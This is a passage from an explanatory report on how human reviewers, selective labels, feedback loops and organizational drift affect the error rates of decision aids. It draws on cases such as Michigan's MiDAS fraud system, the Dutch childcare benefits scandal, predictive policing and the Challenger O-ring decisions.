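Alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond less to alerts when most of them are false, is a reason to tolerate fewer errors, because it leads reviewers to dismiss real cases along with the false ones. Hospital staff could easily develop it, since most of the sepsis alerts described in the previous section were false.

The two tendencies can exist in the same office. Which one dominates probably depends on which response is less work. A busy nurse who can dismiss an alert with one click but has to examine the patient to act on it will tend to dismiss it. A busy benefits officer will tend to confirm a fraud finding if confirming takes one click and clearing it requires a written justification. An organization therefore can't assume that the two biases cancel out.

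Reviewers' accuracy also depends on how often the thing they are looking for appears. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Volunteers who seldom found anything seemed to stop looking too soon.

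Only 14% of the agency's flags are real cases, so its reviewers are close to the middle condition. Lowering the threshold makes real cases rarer among the flags, and reviewers may then mistakenly clear a larger share of those real cases. The same effect could undermine review of a very accurate aid, because the false flags would then be the rare targets. A clerk who has confirmed 99 correct flags in a row may not check the hundredth carefully. But reviewing a benefit claim is a different task from searching an image, so the image-search percentages should not carry over.

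In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Human Judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues report results that at first seem to contradict this. They showed people a long series of dots, from purple to blue, and asked whether each was blue. When the experimenters reduced the share of blue dots, people started to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the experimenters had warned them that blue dots would become rarer. People's ideas of a threatening face and an unethical research proposal also widened as examples of each became rare.

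The two results probably differ because the tasks differ. A hammer in a suitcase is easy to recognize once seen, so the likely error is to overlook it. Nobody overlooks a dot in the middle of a screen, but "blue" has no sharp boundary. Fraud review involves both kinds of task. Investigators may overlook a rare forged document, but they may also begin to treat careless mistakes as fraud once blatant fraud has become uncommon. The second error would increase false positives without any change in the threshold, and it would be drift in the strict sense because nobody would have decided on it.

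### Judges who made little use of the scores

Some reviewers hardly use the aid at all. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) report early results from the pretrial experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*. Court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for everyone arrested but gave it to the judge only if the case number was even. The printout showed scores from 1 to 6 for the risks of missing court and of committing a new crime, the violence flag discussed in the section on costs, and an overall recommendation that the judge was free to ignore.

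| Judge's decision | Without the scores (943 cases) | With the scores (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise to return | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Smaller cash bail (up to about $1,000) | 14.0% | 13.7% |
| Larger cash bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |

Overall, the scores made almost no difference to the judge's decisions, but the judge did not necessarily ignore them. People with higher scores got harsher decisions in both groups, including the one whose scores the judge never saw, so the judge may have been reaching similar conclusions from the same criminal records. Opposite effects may also have canceled out. The judge released 84% of women on a signature with the scores and 79% without them, and there were hints of stricter decisions for men whom the assessment rated as risky. The researchers call these differences suggestive, and the data cover only the first 12 months of a 30-month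 trial in one county.

For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania about a risk tool that the state introduced in 2020 to help them identify people who might suit an alternative to an ordinary sentence. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and called it "useless" and "a waste of time". The state commission that built it also found, in an initial analysis, that it had not affected sentencing. Only 17% of the judges whom Pruss approached agreed to take part, but those who did were probably more familiar with such tools than most, which makes their indifference stronger evidence that judges disregarded the tool.

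Pruss blames the organization more than the judges' attitude to algorithms. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed so much from the tool that judges saw only "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk, and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a background report, but counties already had their own habits for ordering those reports. Judges also got little useful information about the tool.

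If reviewers ignore an aid, neither its false positives nor its hits matter much, and the error rate of the whole process is the reviewers' own, whatever the aid's threshold. It is worse if reviewers ignore the aid selectively. Pruss cites a study in Kentucky, where judges overrode recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones, and racial disparities in pretrial release grew. But discretion can also help. In a Pennsylvania child-welfare office, staff who screened calls reduced the racial gap that their algorithm alone would have produced.

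### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a program called MiDAS to find fraud and impose penalties. MiDAS used fixed rules and had no score or threshold. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. When the wages an employer reported did not match a claim for benefits, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. Claimants had 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they did not reply, the rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even from people who wrote that they had not meant to mislead anyone. The program then sent the notices, demanded repayment with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and could later seize tax refunds and wages.

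The agency later reviewed its findings. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) reports the results for 62,784 cases in which the claimant had not appealed.

| How the agency first decided | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

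(An earlier review of 22,427 computer-only cases had found 93% of them wrong, according to the Associated Press (2017).)

In nearly two thirds of these cases, nobody had checked the flag. The second row may show that review helped, but investigators may also have received stronger cases to begin with. The figures leave out any flags that investigators dropped, so nobody can calculate a catch rate from them. Even with an investigator involved, more than four in ten fraud findings did not stand.

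Staff who decided cases applied the same rules as the computer system, MiDAS. If a claimant had not answered, the rules required both to find fraud. Some staff involvement was also very slight. The court describes two cases against one claimant that employees opened and that the system then moved from "pending" to "closed" within seconds.

A consulting firm had advised Michigan differently, recommending that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review. Even under that plan, disagreeing with the system would have been harder than agreeing, because an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to reject a proposal. The firm also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because they thought it "too punitive on the claimant", though that hesitation had probably protected some innocent people.

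The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), gives reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among cases with some staff involvement. In 72% of them, the agency had taken a person's wages for a three-month quarter and spread them evenly over its weeks. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost the job would appear to have earned $500 every week, including the weeks of unemployment. The federal labor department later disallowed this method. Only about 13% of the 14,454 cases reviewed by then were reversed for other reasons. The averaging errors came from policy, and closer human review would not have prevented them, because the people checking the flags used the same rule.

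Some of the reversed findings may still have been correct. The agency reversed the wage-averaging cases unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often did not. In most of the final review's reversals, claimants had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. So the data match had often found a real overpayment, which became a false accusation of fraud because the policy treated silence as proof of intent.

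Appeals did not reliably prevent the harm either. *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (Michigan Supreme Court, 2022) describes how Grant Bauserman received a bill for $19,910 in December 2014 and protested on time. The agency took his tax refund the following June and did not conclude until September that he had been entitled to his benefits. It had stopped deciding fraud cases by computer alone in August 2015. The state later agreed to a $20 million settlement (State of Michigan, 2022), although a federal appeals court then ruled in favor of agency supervisors in a separate case (*Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, Justia, 2023).

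The Michigan agency removed the human check from most cases at once, and so came to tolerate far more false positives. This was a single, documented change rather than gradual drift.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs. About 583,000 households were receiving this benefit when the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, investigated how the tax administration handled it. The administration used a risk model to select applications for checking. An official then examined each selected application by hand and decided whether to pay the full amount or a different one. On paper, this was the arrangement that people who argue for human review recommend.

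The model itself also did harm. It used whether an applicant had Dutch nationality as an input, and in 2020 the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this unlawful and discriminatory. Careful review doesn't fix this kind of problem. Suppose 5% of applications contain a mistake, among citizens and non-citizens alike, but officials check 10% of non-citizens and 2% of citizens. Even reviewers who never erred would find mistakes in 0.5% of non-citizens' applications and 0.1% of citizens', so non-citizens would look five times as dishonest. The administration stopped using the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with data protection law.

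Much of the worst harm, however, came from what officials did once they suspected a family, whatever had prompted the suspicion. They investigated some families without a score, because they suspected the family's childcare agency. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, found that the administration had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The Independent reported that a simple administrative error could set off a fraud investigation. Under an "all or nothing" approach, parents who could not document part of what they had paid for childcare could have to repay the whole year's benefit.

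This policy made the accuracy of review almost irrelevant. An official could correctly find that a form was incomplete, which is a hit if any irregularity counts as a real case, and the family could still face ruin. No threshold or catch rate would have prevented that. Judges were a further layer of review, but Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024) reports that a later parliamentary inquiry criticized the country's highest administrative court for continuing to approve the approach even after its disastrous consequences were known. The court had apologized to parents in 2021. These findings describe a harsh policy that officials and judges kept in place for years, rather than a standard that slipped gradually.

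The number of families compensated is not a count of false positives either. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) relays an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources said at least 20,000 of the parents paid were not victims.

### When review does reduce errors

Reviewers need information that the aid did not use. In Michigan, 15% of the early reversals happened because staff reached the claimant and learned something new, and another 7.5% because they considered information that had arrived after the original decision. A phone call before the finding might have prevented many of these errors. A reviewer who sees only the aid's data and follows its rules will mostly repeat its mistakes. An explanation from the aid is a poor substitute for new information. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased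 over-reliance, and other work in which they reduced it when checking the machine's answer was easier than solving the task alone.

Reviewers are also less likely to over-rely on the AI if they form a view before seeing its recommendation, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. But the dermatologists did this and still gave up a third of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them. This approach also takes longer, so an organization that adopts it has to review fewer flags or hire more reviewers.

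Disagreeing with the AI must be no harder or riskier for reviewers than agreeing with it. If clearing a flag requires a manager's signature, confirming it should require one too. The organization should also delay any penalty until the review is over, because clearing someone after their tax refund has been taken corrects the record but does not prevent the harm.

Finally, the organization has to measure the catch rate. It can mix flags already known to be false or real into the ordinary queue, without telling reviewers which ones are planted. If reviewers reject 35 of 50 planted false flags, the estimated catch rate is about 70%, and the true rate is probably between 56% and 81%. The planted real flags show how often reviewers dismiss flags they should have confirmed. An organization that wants to lower its threshold because review works well should repeat the test with the larger number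 of flags the lower threshold would produce, since reviewers had more time for each flag when the old rate was measured.

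## Which errors an organization sees

A lender that starts refusing more applicants will probably see its default rate fall. It won't learn which of the newly refused applicants would have repaid, because it never lent to them. The change will look like a success in the lender's records even if most of those applicants were good borrowers. Many organizations that loosen a threshold have the same problem, because the decision that causes the extra errors also prevents them from observing those errors.

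### Selective labels

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A label is the true outcome of a case, such as whether a borrower repaid. Labels are selective when an organization observes them only for cases that it treated one way. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant would come back for trial only if it releases the defendant.

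Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) faced this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, which studied records of more than 750,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them, and 15% of those released failed to appear in court. Nobody knows how many of the other 26% would have failed to appear. If we treat detention as the flag, the court can count its misses (released defendants who failed to appear) but not its false positives (detained defendants who would have appeared). A court that lowered its threshold for detention would record fewer missed court dates but could not count the people it had jailed needlessly.

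The researchers partly solved the problem by comparing lenient judges with strict ones. New York assigns cases to judges almost at random, so the judges see similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83%, and the outcomes for all those people are known. From this released group, the researchers removed the people their algorithm rated riskiest until the release rate matched that of a stricter group of judges. The second most lenient fifth of judges had 9.9% fewer failures to appear than the most lenient fifth. With the same number of detentions, the algorithm would have reduced failures to appear by 20.1%.

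Lakkaraju and colleagues call this approach contraction. It assumes that lenient judges are no better than strict ones at using information missing from the data, such as a defendant's manner in court. It can only test decisions stricter than those of the lenient judges, since it can't show what would have happened to the 17% whom even they detained. An organization that applies one threshold to everybody has no lenient group to start from.

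### Who could notice each error

The errors an organization can see are often the ones that cost it money. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to compare an AI system with its loan officers. The company could check whether the borrower had repaid when an officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, but it had no repayment record when an officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved. It could therefore see the loans that defaulted, which mostly hurt the lender, but not the mistaken refusals, which mostly hurt applicants.

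Other sectors have different blind spots. The times in the table are only typical.

| Decision | Who suffers a false positive | Who could notice, and when | Who suffers a miss | Who could notice, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | Applicant who would have repaid | Perhaps a rival lender, after months | Lender | Lender, after months |
| Card payments | Customer whose payment fails | Customer, at once; bank, if the customer calls | Cardholder or bank | Cardholder, within days or weeks |
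| Benefit and insurance claims | Honest claimant | Claimant, when payment stops; agency, after an appeal | Taxpayers or other policyholders | Possibly nobody |
| Money laundering | Customer whom the bank reports | Possibly nobody | Victims of the underlying crime | Investigators, years later if at all |
| Medical triage | Patient who gets needless tests | Staff, within hours or days | Patient | Doctors, within hours to months, if they recognize the cause |
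| Police patrols | Residents of over-patrolled areas | Residents, within weeks | Crime victims elsewhere | Victims, at once; police, if victims report it |
| Face matching | Passer-by | Passer-by and officer, within minutes | Public | Usually nobody |

People may not know that an aid has flagged them, in which case they can't appeal. American law forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them for suspicious activity. *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) describes how a Chicago police commander paid a surprise visit to 22-year-old Robert McDaniel in 2013 and warned him not to commit further crimes. McDaniel had no violent record but was on a police list of about 400 people forecast to be involved in violence.

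A hospital may miss a model's error when doctors attribute a death to the disease, though an earlier alert would have prevented it. It may also miss errors when patients go elsewhere for later care. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives the example of a hospital that tests a model for predicting complications within 30 days but has no record of what happened to patients whom other hospitals treated afterward. Linking the hospitals' records could recover those outcomes, but collecting more of the same incomplete records could not.

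Fraud data can also miss real frauds. A confirmed fraud is almost certainly real, but an unconfirmed case may be innocent, or nobody may have audited it, or the audit may have failed. *Fraud Detection via Bayesian Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Gaussian Processes and Multilayer Networks* (2026) builds this uncertainty into its model. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) found that an online platform had banned many accounts only under later fraud cases, so some flags that at first looked like false positives were correct.

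A model can therefore score well against past decisions without being good at finding fraud. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of simulated business tasks for AI agents, GPT-6 Astra had to identify delivery couriers who stole orders. It used the company's earlier enforcement decisions as labels, although these were reliable in only one direction, and reached an AUC of 0.932 against them. The task's instructions recommended these labels, so the result is weak evidence of which labels the model would have chosen on its own. But a fraud team that did the same could easily mistake agreement with its own past decisions for accuracy.

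### Estimating what refused applicants would have done

Lenders have long used reject inference to estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. The crudest method is to count all of them as defaulters. Another is to train a model on accepted borrowers and use it to label the refused ones. In a third, called parceling, lenders group refused applicants by score and assume that each group would default somewhat more often than accepted borrowers with similar scores.

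*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) sets out two assumptions needed to label refused applicants with a model trained on accepted ones. First, refused and accepted applicants with the same recorded features must be equally likely to repay. This fails if loan officers turned people down for reasons missing from the data. Parceling allows for a difference in repayment between the two groups, but somebody has to guess its size. Second, the lender must accept some applicants of every kind. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this assumption is rarely reasonable, because people whom everyone refuses never appear among the accepted. The model can only extrapolate for these applicants.

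*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) reports an unusually good test of these methods. Monedo, an online lender, had approved 1,967 small loans in Spain at random, including loans to people it would normally refuse. Only four of nine correction methods ranked above ignoring the refused applicants, and counting them all as defaulters did worst. The best method, the researchers' own, reduced the share of bad loans among approved applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%.

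The researchers gained much more from correcting how they tested the model. Testing on accepted borrowers alone gave an AUC that was off by about 0.12. The error fell to about 0.01 when they added refused applicants, whose outcomes they drew at random using default probabilities from an earlier model. In a simulation, a lender that tested its model only on past borrowers would have expected about 1.4% of its new loans to go bad, but the true figure was about 21%. A lender planning to approve more applicants, and so to accept more misses, should be wary of forecasts based only on its existing customers.

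Another approach is to look at refused applicants' other debts. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) tracked American mortgage applicants' credit reports and checked whether they had fallen behind on any other loan or card 24 months later. This replaces a guess with real behavior, but it assumes that people who keep up with a credit card would also keep up with a mortgage, and some might manage the card only because they didn't get the mortgage.

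### Approving some refusals at random

Monedo's random approvals also give a direct but rough estimate of its false positives, the good customers it refused. Of the people approved at random, 66% fell at least three months behind, compared with 39% of those accepted in the usual way. Kozodoi and colleagues put the usual acceptance rate at 20% to 40%. If the two samples are otherwise comparable, 16% to 27% of the people Monedo normally refused would have been good customers. Without the random approvals, Monedo could not have ruled out any share from zero to 100%.

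The method needs few assumptions. The choice has to be random, staff must not override it, and the loans must have the same terms as ordinary ones. The lender also has to wait for the outcomes and absorb the losses, which is easiest when loans are small. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (2022) describes a Nigerian lender that approved 4% of new applicants whatever their score, for first loans of about $3 to $36. The purpose was to study the borrowers' welfare, but the same design would test a cut-off.

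A mortgage lender would find it far more expensive to approve, at random, some applicants it would otherwise refuse, and a default can also do lasting harm to the borrower. The lender could limit random approvals to applicants just short of the cut-off. This would show whether to move the cut-off slightly, but not how many good borrowers the lender refuses overall.

### Testing below the threshold

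In fraud detection and medicine, the missing outcomes are mostly those of unflagged cases. The equivalent remedy is a broader version of the below-threshold testing that U.S. Bank abandoned, with the sample drawn from all unflagged cases, not just those near the threshold.

Suppose an aid leaves 1,000,000 payments unflagged in a year. Investigators pick 500 at random, examine them thoroughly, and find 5 that the aid should have flagged:

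5 ÷ 500 = 1%

1% × 1,000,000 = 10,000 estimated misses

The estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only five real cases. The standard exact method gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 2.32%, so the aid probably missed between about 3,300 and 23,200 cases. If the miss rate were 0.33%, a sample of 500 would contain five or more real cases only 2.5% of the time. If it were 2.32%, the sample would contain five or fewer only 2.5% of the time. A common shortcut, 1% ± 1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 500), gives 1,300 to 18,700 missed cases, but it is unreliable with so few real cases in the sample.

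If the aid correctly flagged 20,000 cases in the same year, its estimated sensitivity is 20,000 ÷ 30,000, or 67%, with a plausible range of 46% to 86%. That range is wide, but it would still disprove a claim that the aid catches 95% of cases. Reviewing 2,000 payments and finding 20 real cases would narrow the range of misses to about 6,100 to 15,400. If a review of 500 payments found none, there could still be about 7,400 misses.

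Small samples are much worse at detecting gradual loosening. If the number of misses rose from 10,000 to 15,000, a new sample of 500 would contain seven or eight real cases on average instead of five, a difference that chance could easily produce. The organization would need to review roughly 7,700 cases each time to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If a team tests only 500 a year, a finding of "no significant change" may be weak evidence that misses have not increased.

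The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognize every real case they examine. If they recognize only 80%, the estimate rises from 10,000 to 12,500. Reviewing random cases also leaves less time for suspicious ones. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes this as a trade-off between detecting fraud and learning about it. An insurer that investigates only the claims its model already flags will learn nothing about new kinds of fraud.

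An organization can get more from its reviews by choosing some of them deliberately. In an experiment on loans with known outcomes, Mansouri hid some of the outcomes and then revealed about 16% of the hidden ones. Revealing the cases expected to most reduce uncertainty about the largest prediction errors removed a median of 61% of that uncertainty, compared with 16% for random cases. The result depends on an assumed limit to how much hidden cases differ from visible ones. A sensible plan would use random reviews to estimate total errors and targeted reviews to look for the worst ones.

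### When patrols produce the records

Police have a different problem when software decides where officers go, because officers then record the crimes they find there. Lum and Isaac studied this using the published algorithm of PredPol, whose software forecasts where crime will occur. In Oakland, police made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city. The researchers ran the algorithm on these records and found that it would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

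They then simulated what would happen if officers found 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. Those extra crimes went into the next day's data, and the algorithm increasingly predicted that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted.

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, worked out why with a simple model. One officer patrols area A or area B each day, choosing at random in proportion to the crimes recorded in each so far (*n*_A and *n*_B). A visit to A finds a crime with probability λ_A, and a visit to B with probability λ_B. The chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is then

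*n*_A λ_A ÷ (*n*_A λ_A + *n*_B λ_B)

Suppose crime is equally common in both areas, but A starts with 60 recorded crimes and B with 40. The officer goes to A 60% of the time, so on average 60% of new records also come from A, which seems to confirm the old imbalance. The shares drift with chance before settling, but nothing pulls them toward 50%. The result is more extreme when the areas' crime rates differ. If patrols find crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, the officer eventually goes only to B.

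Reports from residents don't depend on where officers are, so they weaken the loop, but in the model they don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that officers find, in proportion to how often they patrol the area. If officers spend 900 of 1,000 days in A and 100 in B, and find crime on 10% of days in each, they will record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of the crimes from A and 10% of those from B leaves nine in each, so the areas correctly appear alike. In simulations with the Oakland data, this correction brought patrols close to the true crime rates.

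PredPol objected that it does not forecast drug crime, because police can enforce drug laws selectively, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. This is a good objection to applying the Oakland result to burglary or car theft, which victims usually report themselves, but it is incomplete because reporting varies too. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington where police were more likely to record complaints from middle-class residents, and people in racially mixed communities were less willing to complain. The correction that Ensign and colleagues proposed depends on reports and discoveries tracking true crime rates, and they acknowledge that it might fail otherwise.

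Another objection is that human analysts may do no better. The Markup (2021) notes that Lum and Isaac did not use PredPol's actual predictions, and reports that the company's founders later found similar overall arrest rates for people of color in Los Angeles whether software or analysts chose the locations. This is evidence that the software didn't make matters worse than existing practice, but there could still be a loop, since analysts who rely on police records could create the same one.

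The mechanism is convincing, but the evidence for the size of its effect comes from simulations. In one, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), simulated patrols in Baltimore became more concentrated over about a year. None of these studies measures how much the loop shifted a real police force's patrols.

### The loosening most likely to go unnoticed

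In lending, a rise in false positives is hard to see. A lender that refuses more good applicants loses some profit but gets no list of the people it wrongly turned away. A rise in bad loans does become visible, but only after months in which the extra lending looks profitable. Card payments are similar, because cardholders report stolen money more reliably than they tell the bank that a declined payment was genuine.

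A rise in misses is harder to notice in benefit fraud, insurance fraud and money laundering. False accusations can also stay hidden for a long time, as they did in Michigan, but an accused claimant has a reason to protest. Nobody has a similar reason to report a fraud that succeeded. Medical triage also tends to hide misses, especially when patients were already very ill or went to another hospital. Staff notice false alarms every day, so a hospital gets far more complaints about a threshold that is too low than about one that is too high.

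In policing, the kind of error that can rise unnoticed depends on the tool. With live facial recognition, it is missed faces, for the reasons given in the first section. With patrol forecasts, it is false positives, meaning areas that get extra patrols without having more crime than others. Officers sent to such an area will usually find some crime, and a force that counts each discovery as a success will have no reason to send them elsewhere.

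## Normalization of deviance and other accounts of drift

An organization can also see its errors clearly and still come to accept them. NASA's engineers measured damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets to a thousandth of an inch, but NASA kept launching. On January 28, 1986, a seal failed and the shuttle Challenger broke apart, killing its crew of seven. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the history of that launch in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She used the term "normalization of deviance" for the process by which a group comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable.

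Hers is one of several explanations of how standards slip, and they point to different remedies. Replacing a manager may help if the manager was hiding a problem, but it probably won't help if everybody involved, including the replacement, believes there is no problem.

### The O-ring record

Each shuttle booster was made of steel segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint between segments against the hot gas inside. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch the rings, so the original standard allowed no damage to them (Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, 1986).

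| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | No review before the next flight discussed it |
| February 1984 | Gas burned primary rings in two joints | Engineers calculated that damage could reach 0.090 inches at most, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had held in the laboratory |
| January 1985 | Gas got past primary rings, and heat reached a backup ring | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but ... acceptable" |
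| April 1985 | A primary ring lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and its backup lost 0.032 | NASA blamed a weak leak test, placed a formal constraint on launches, and waived it for each later flight |

The 1984 limit left a margin of about 5% and assumed that the primary ring would seal. In April 1985 a primary ring didn't seal, and it eroded by nearly twice the supposed maximum. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, suggested to NASA's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, that this result also cast doubt on the analysis of the other joints. Mulloy answered that the leak test explained the failure and that NASA had since made the test stronger.

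Damage became more frequent over time, and NASA accepted more kinds of it: first a burned primary ring, then gas leaking past a primary ring, then a burned backup ring. But the 0.053-inch burn from 1981 was still the deepest on any recovered booster in the type of joint that later failed on Challenger. Reviewers concentrated on damage outside their earlier experience, so each case they accepted made similar damage less likely to get attention.

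NASA made the damage more common while trying to prevent leaks. It raised the air pressure in the leak test to catch bad seals more reliably, although engineers knew that the higher pressure could blow holes in the protective putty and let jets of hot gas reach the rings. In the first nine flights, inspectors had found damage in only one joint of the type that later failed. After the change, they found it on more than half of missions.

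### How the damage came to seem normal

According to Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan at first expected to find misconduct, and worked through 160 of the commission's interviews and 122,000 pages of NASA material. She came to think that the people involved had made a series of decisions that seemed reasonable to them at the time.

Vaughan explains in a chapter for a history published by NASA (2006) that accepting booster damage once set a precedent for accepting it again. The shuttle was experimental, and every mission produced unexpected faults in many parts, so one more did not stand out. The warnings were also hard to interpret. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was often followed by one with little or none, and engineers concluded that they had fixed the problem. Others were weak, because the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Eventually the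 damage became routine, and engineers took its regularity as a sign that the boosters were working as predicted.

Vaughan also points to production pressure at NASA, which depended on Congress for money every year and had to keep to its launch schedule. NASA stopped flights for obvious dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not to fully analyze an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate.

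The other is what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, in which the way an organization divides work and information hides the seriousness of a problem from the people meant to oversee it, even when nobody is trying to conceal it. In February 1985, for example, Thiokol's analysis of the O-rings reached one level of review as an 18-page briefing that named low temperature as a concern. By the top-level review, it had become a single chart that did not mention temperature. The senior officials relied on the project team for their engineering information, so their approval mostly repeated the team's judgment.

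Vaughan's most surprising claim is that the engineers and managers thought they were following the rules. They had sent each problem through the required reviews, which persuaded them they had done everything possible to make the flight safe. The Field Guide, a collection of research summaries, goes further and says that no rules were broken in Vaughan's account.

That stronger version is hard to reconcile with the commission's evidence. NASA required staff to report launch constraints to a higher level of management, but staff did not report the 1985 constraint. Mulloy waived it six times in a row, and the commission found no mention of the waivers in the flight reviews. In December 1985 Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, recommended closing the O-ring problem in the tracking system while a team was still trying to solve it, and a colleague passed the request on to NASA. Russell later explained,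 "Because I was asked to do it." People can break a rule while believing they are acting properly, so Vaughan may still be right about what those involved believed.

Not everyone shared the belief, either. A 1979 NASA memo called Thiokol's position on the joint design "completely unacceptable", and Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned in July 1985 that a failure could kill the crew. The night before the launch, engineers worried about the very cold forecast recommended waiting. They lacked the data to persuade NASA's managers that flying was unsafe, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

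Much of the missing evidence was already in NASA's records. That night the managers compared temperatures only for flights with O-ring damage, and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest would be about 1 in 300. The joint temperature on the morning of the launch was 31°F.

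### Other ways that standards slip

Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, focused more on the pressures people work under than on what they believe. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) pictures work inside a space with three edges. Beyond one the organization goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have too much to do, and beyond the third accidents happen. Managers cut costs to stay away from the first edge, and workers save effort to stay away from the second. Both move the work toward the third edge, while safety campaigns push it back. People also keep trying small variations in how they work, so they are always finding ways to shift within this space.

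An organization can drift without any one person seeing the whole change. Rasmussen's example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. People responsible for its design, passengers, timetable and crew had each tried to save money or time, and their separate choices combined to make one mistake fatal. Rasmussen also thinks that people practically never follow rules to the letter, because rule writers can't foresee every situation. An investigator will therefore nearly always find a broken rule after an accident.

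In 1994 two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. In *Friendly Fire* (2000), Scott Snook, an American army officer and organizational researcher, blamed "practical drift", the slow departure of everyday practice from written procedures. Leemann (2011), in *Practical drift and writing safety rules*, summarizes the cause as procedures that are too tight. Each unit loosens the rules to suit its everyday work, which does no harm until a rare event in which one unit depends on another having followed the original rules.

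Sidney Dekker's *Drift into Failure* (2011) builds on both accounts. Dekker argues that a complex organization can fail through a long series of small, normal-looking steps without any part being broken, and that regulators may approve those steps. One of his examples is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000, killing 88 people, after a poorly greased screw in its tail wore out. Over the years, the interval between greasings had grown from about 300 flight hours to about 2,550. Of all these cases, this one most resembles the loosening of a threshold, because a written number changed.

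A standard may also loosen for simpler reasons. People may knowingly break it and hide this, which is ordinary misconduct, or they may openly decide that a looser standard is worth the extra errors. *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching text on industrial safety, also distinguishes drift from deliberate incrementalism, in which someone introduces a large change in small steps so that opponents won't notice, although the two could look identical on a graph.

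| Explanation | Why the standard slips | How it might look with an alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization of deviance | The last accepted departure becomes the new baseline | A team with a 5% limit on misses accepts 6% because nobody was hurt, then 7% because it is close to 6% |
| Migration toward the boundary | Cost and workload push many separate decisions the same way | One department cuts reviewers while another adds customers, and neither sees the combined effect |
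| Practical drift | Staff adapt rules that suit their daily work badly | Reviewers clear repeat alerts unread, while the people who set the threshold assume that someone reads them all |
| Drift into failure | Small steps add up, and overseers approve them | An auditor compares each year's threshold only with the previous year's |
| Misconduct | People know the standard and hide that they are breaking it | A manager deletes test results from a report |
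| Deliberate trade-off | People decide that the benefit is worth the extra errors | A clinic raises its threshold after comparing tests saved with cases missed |

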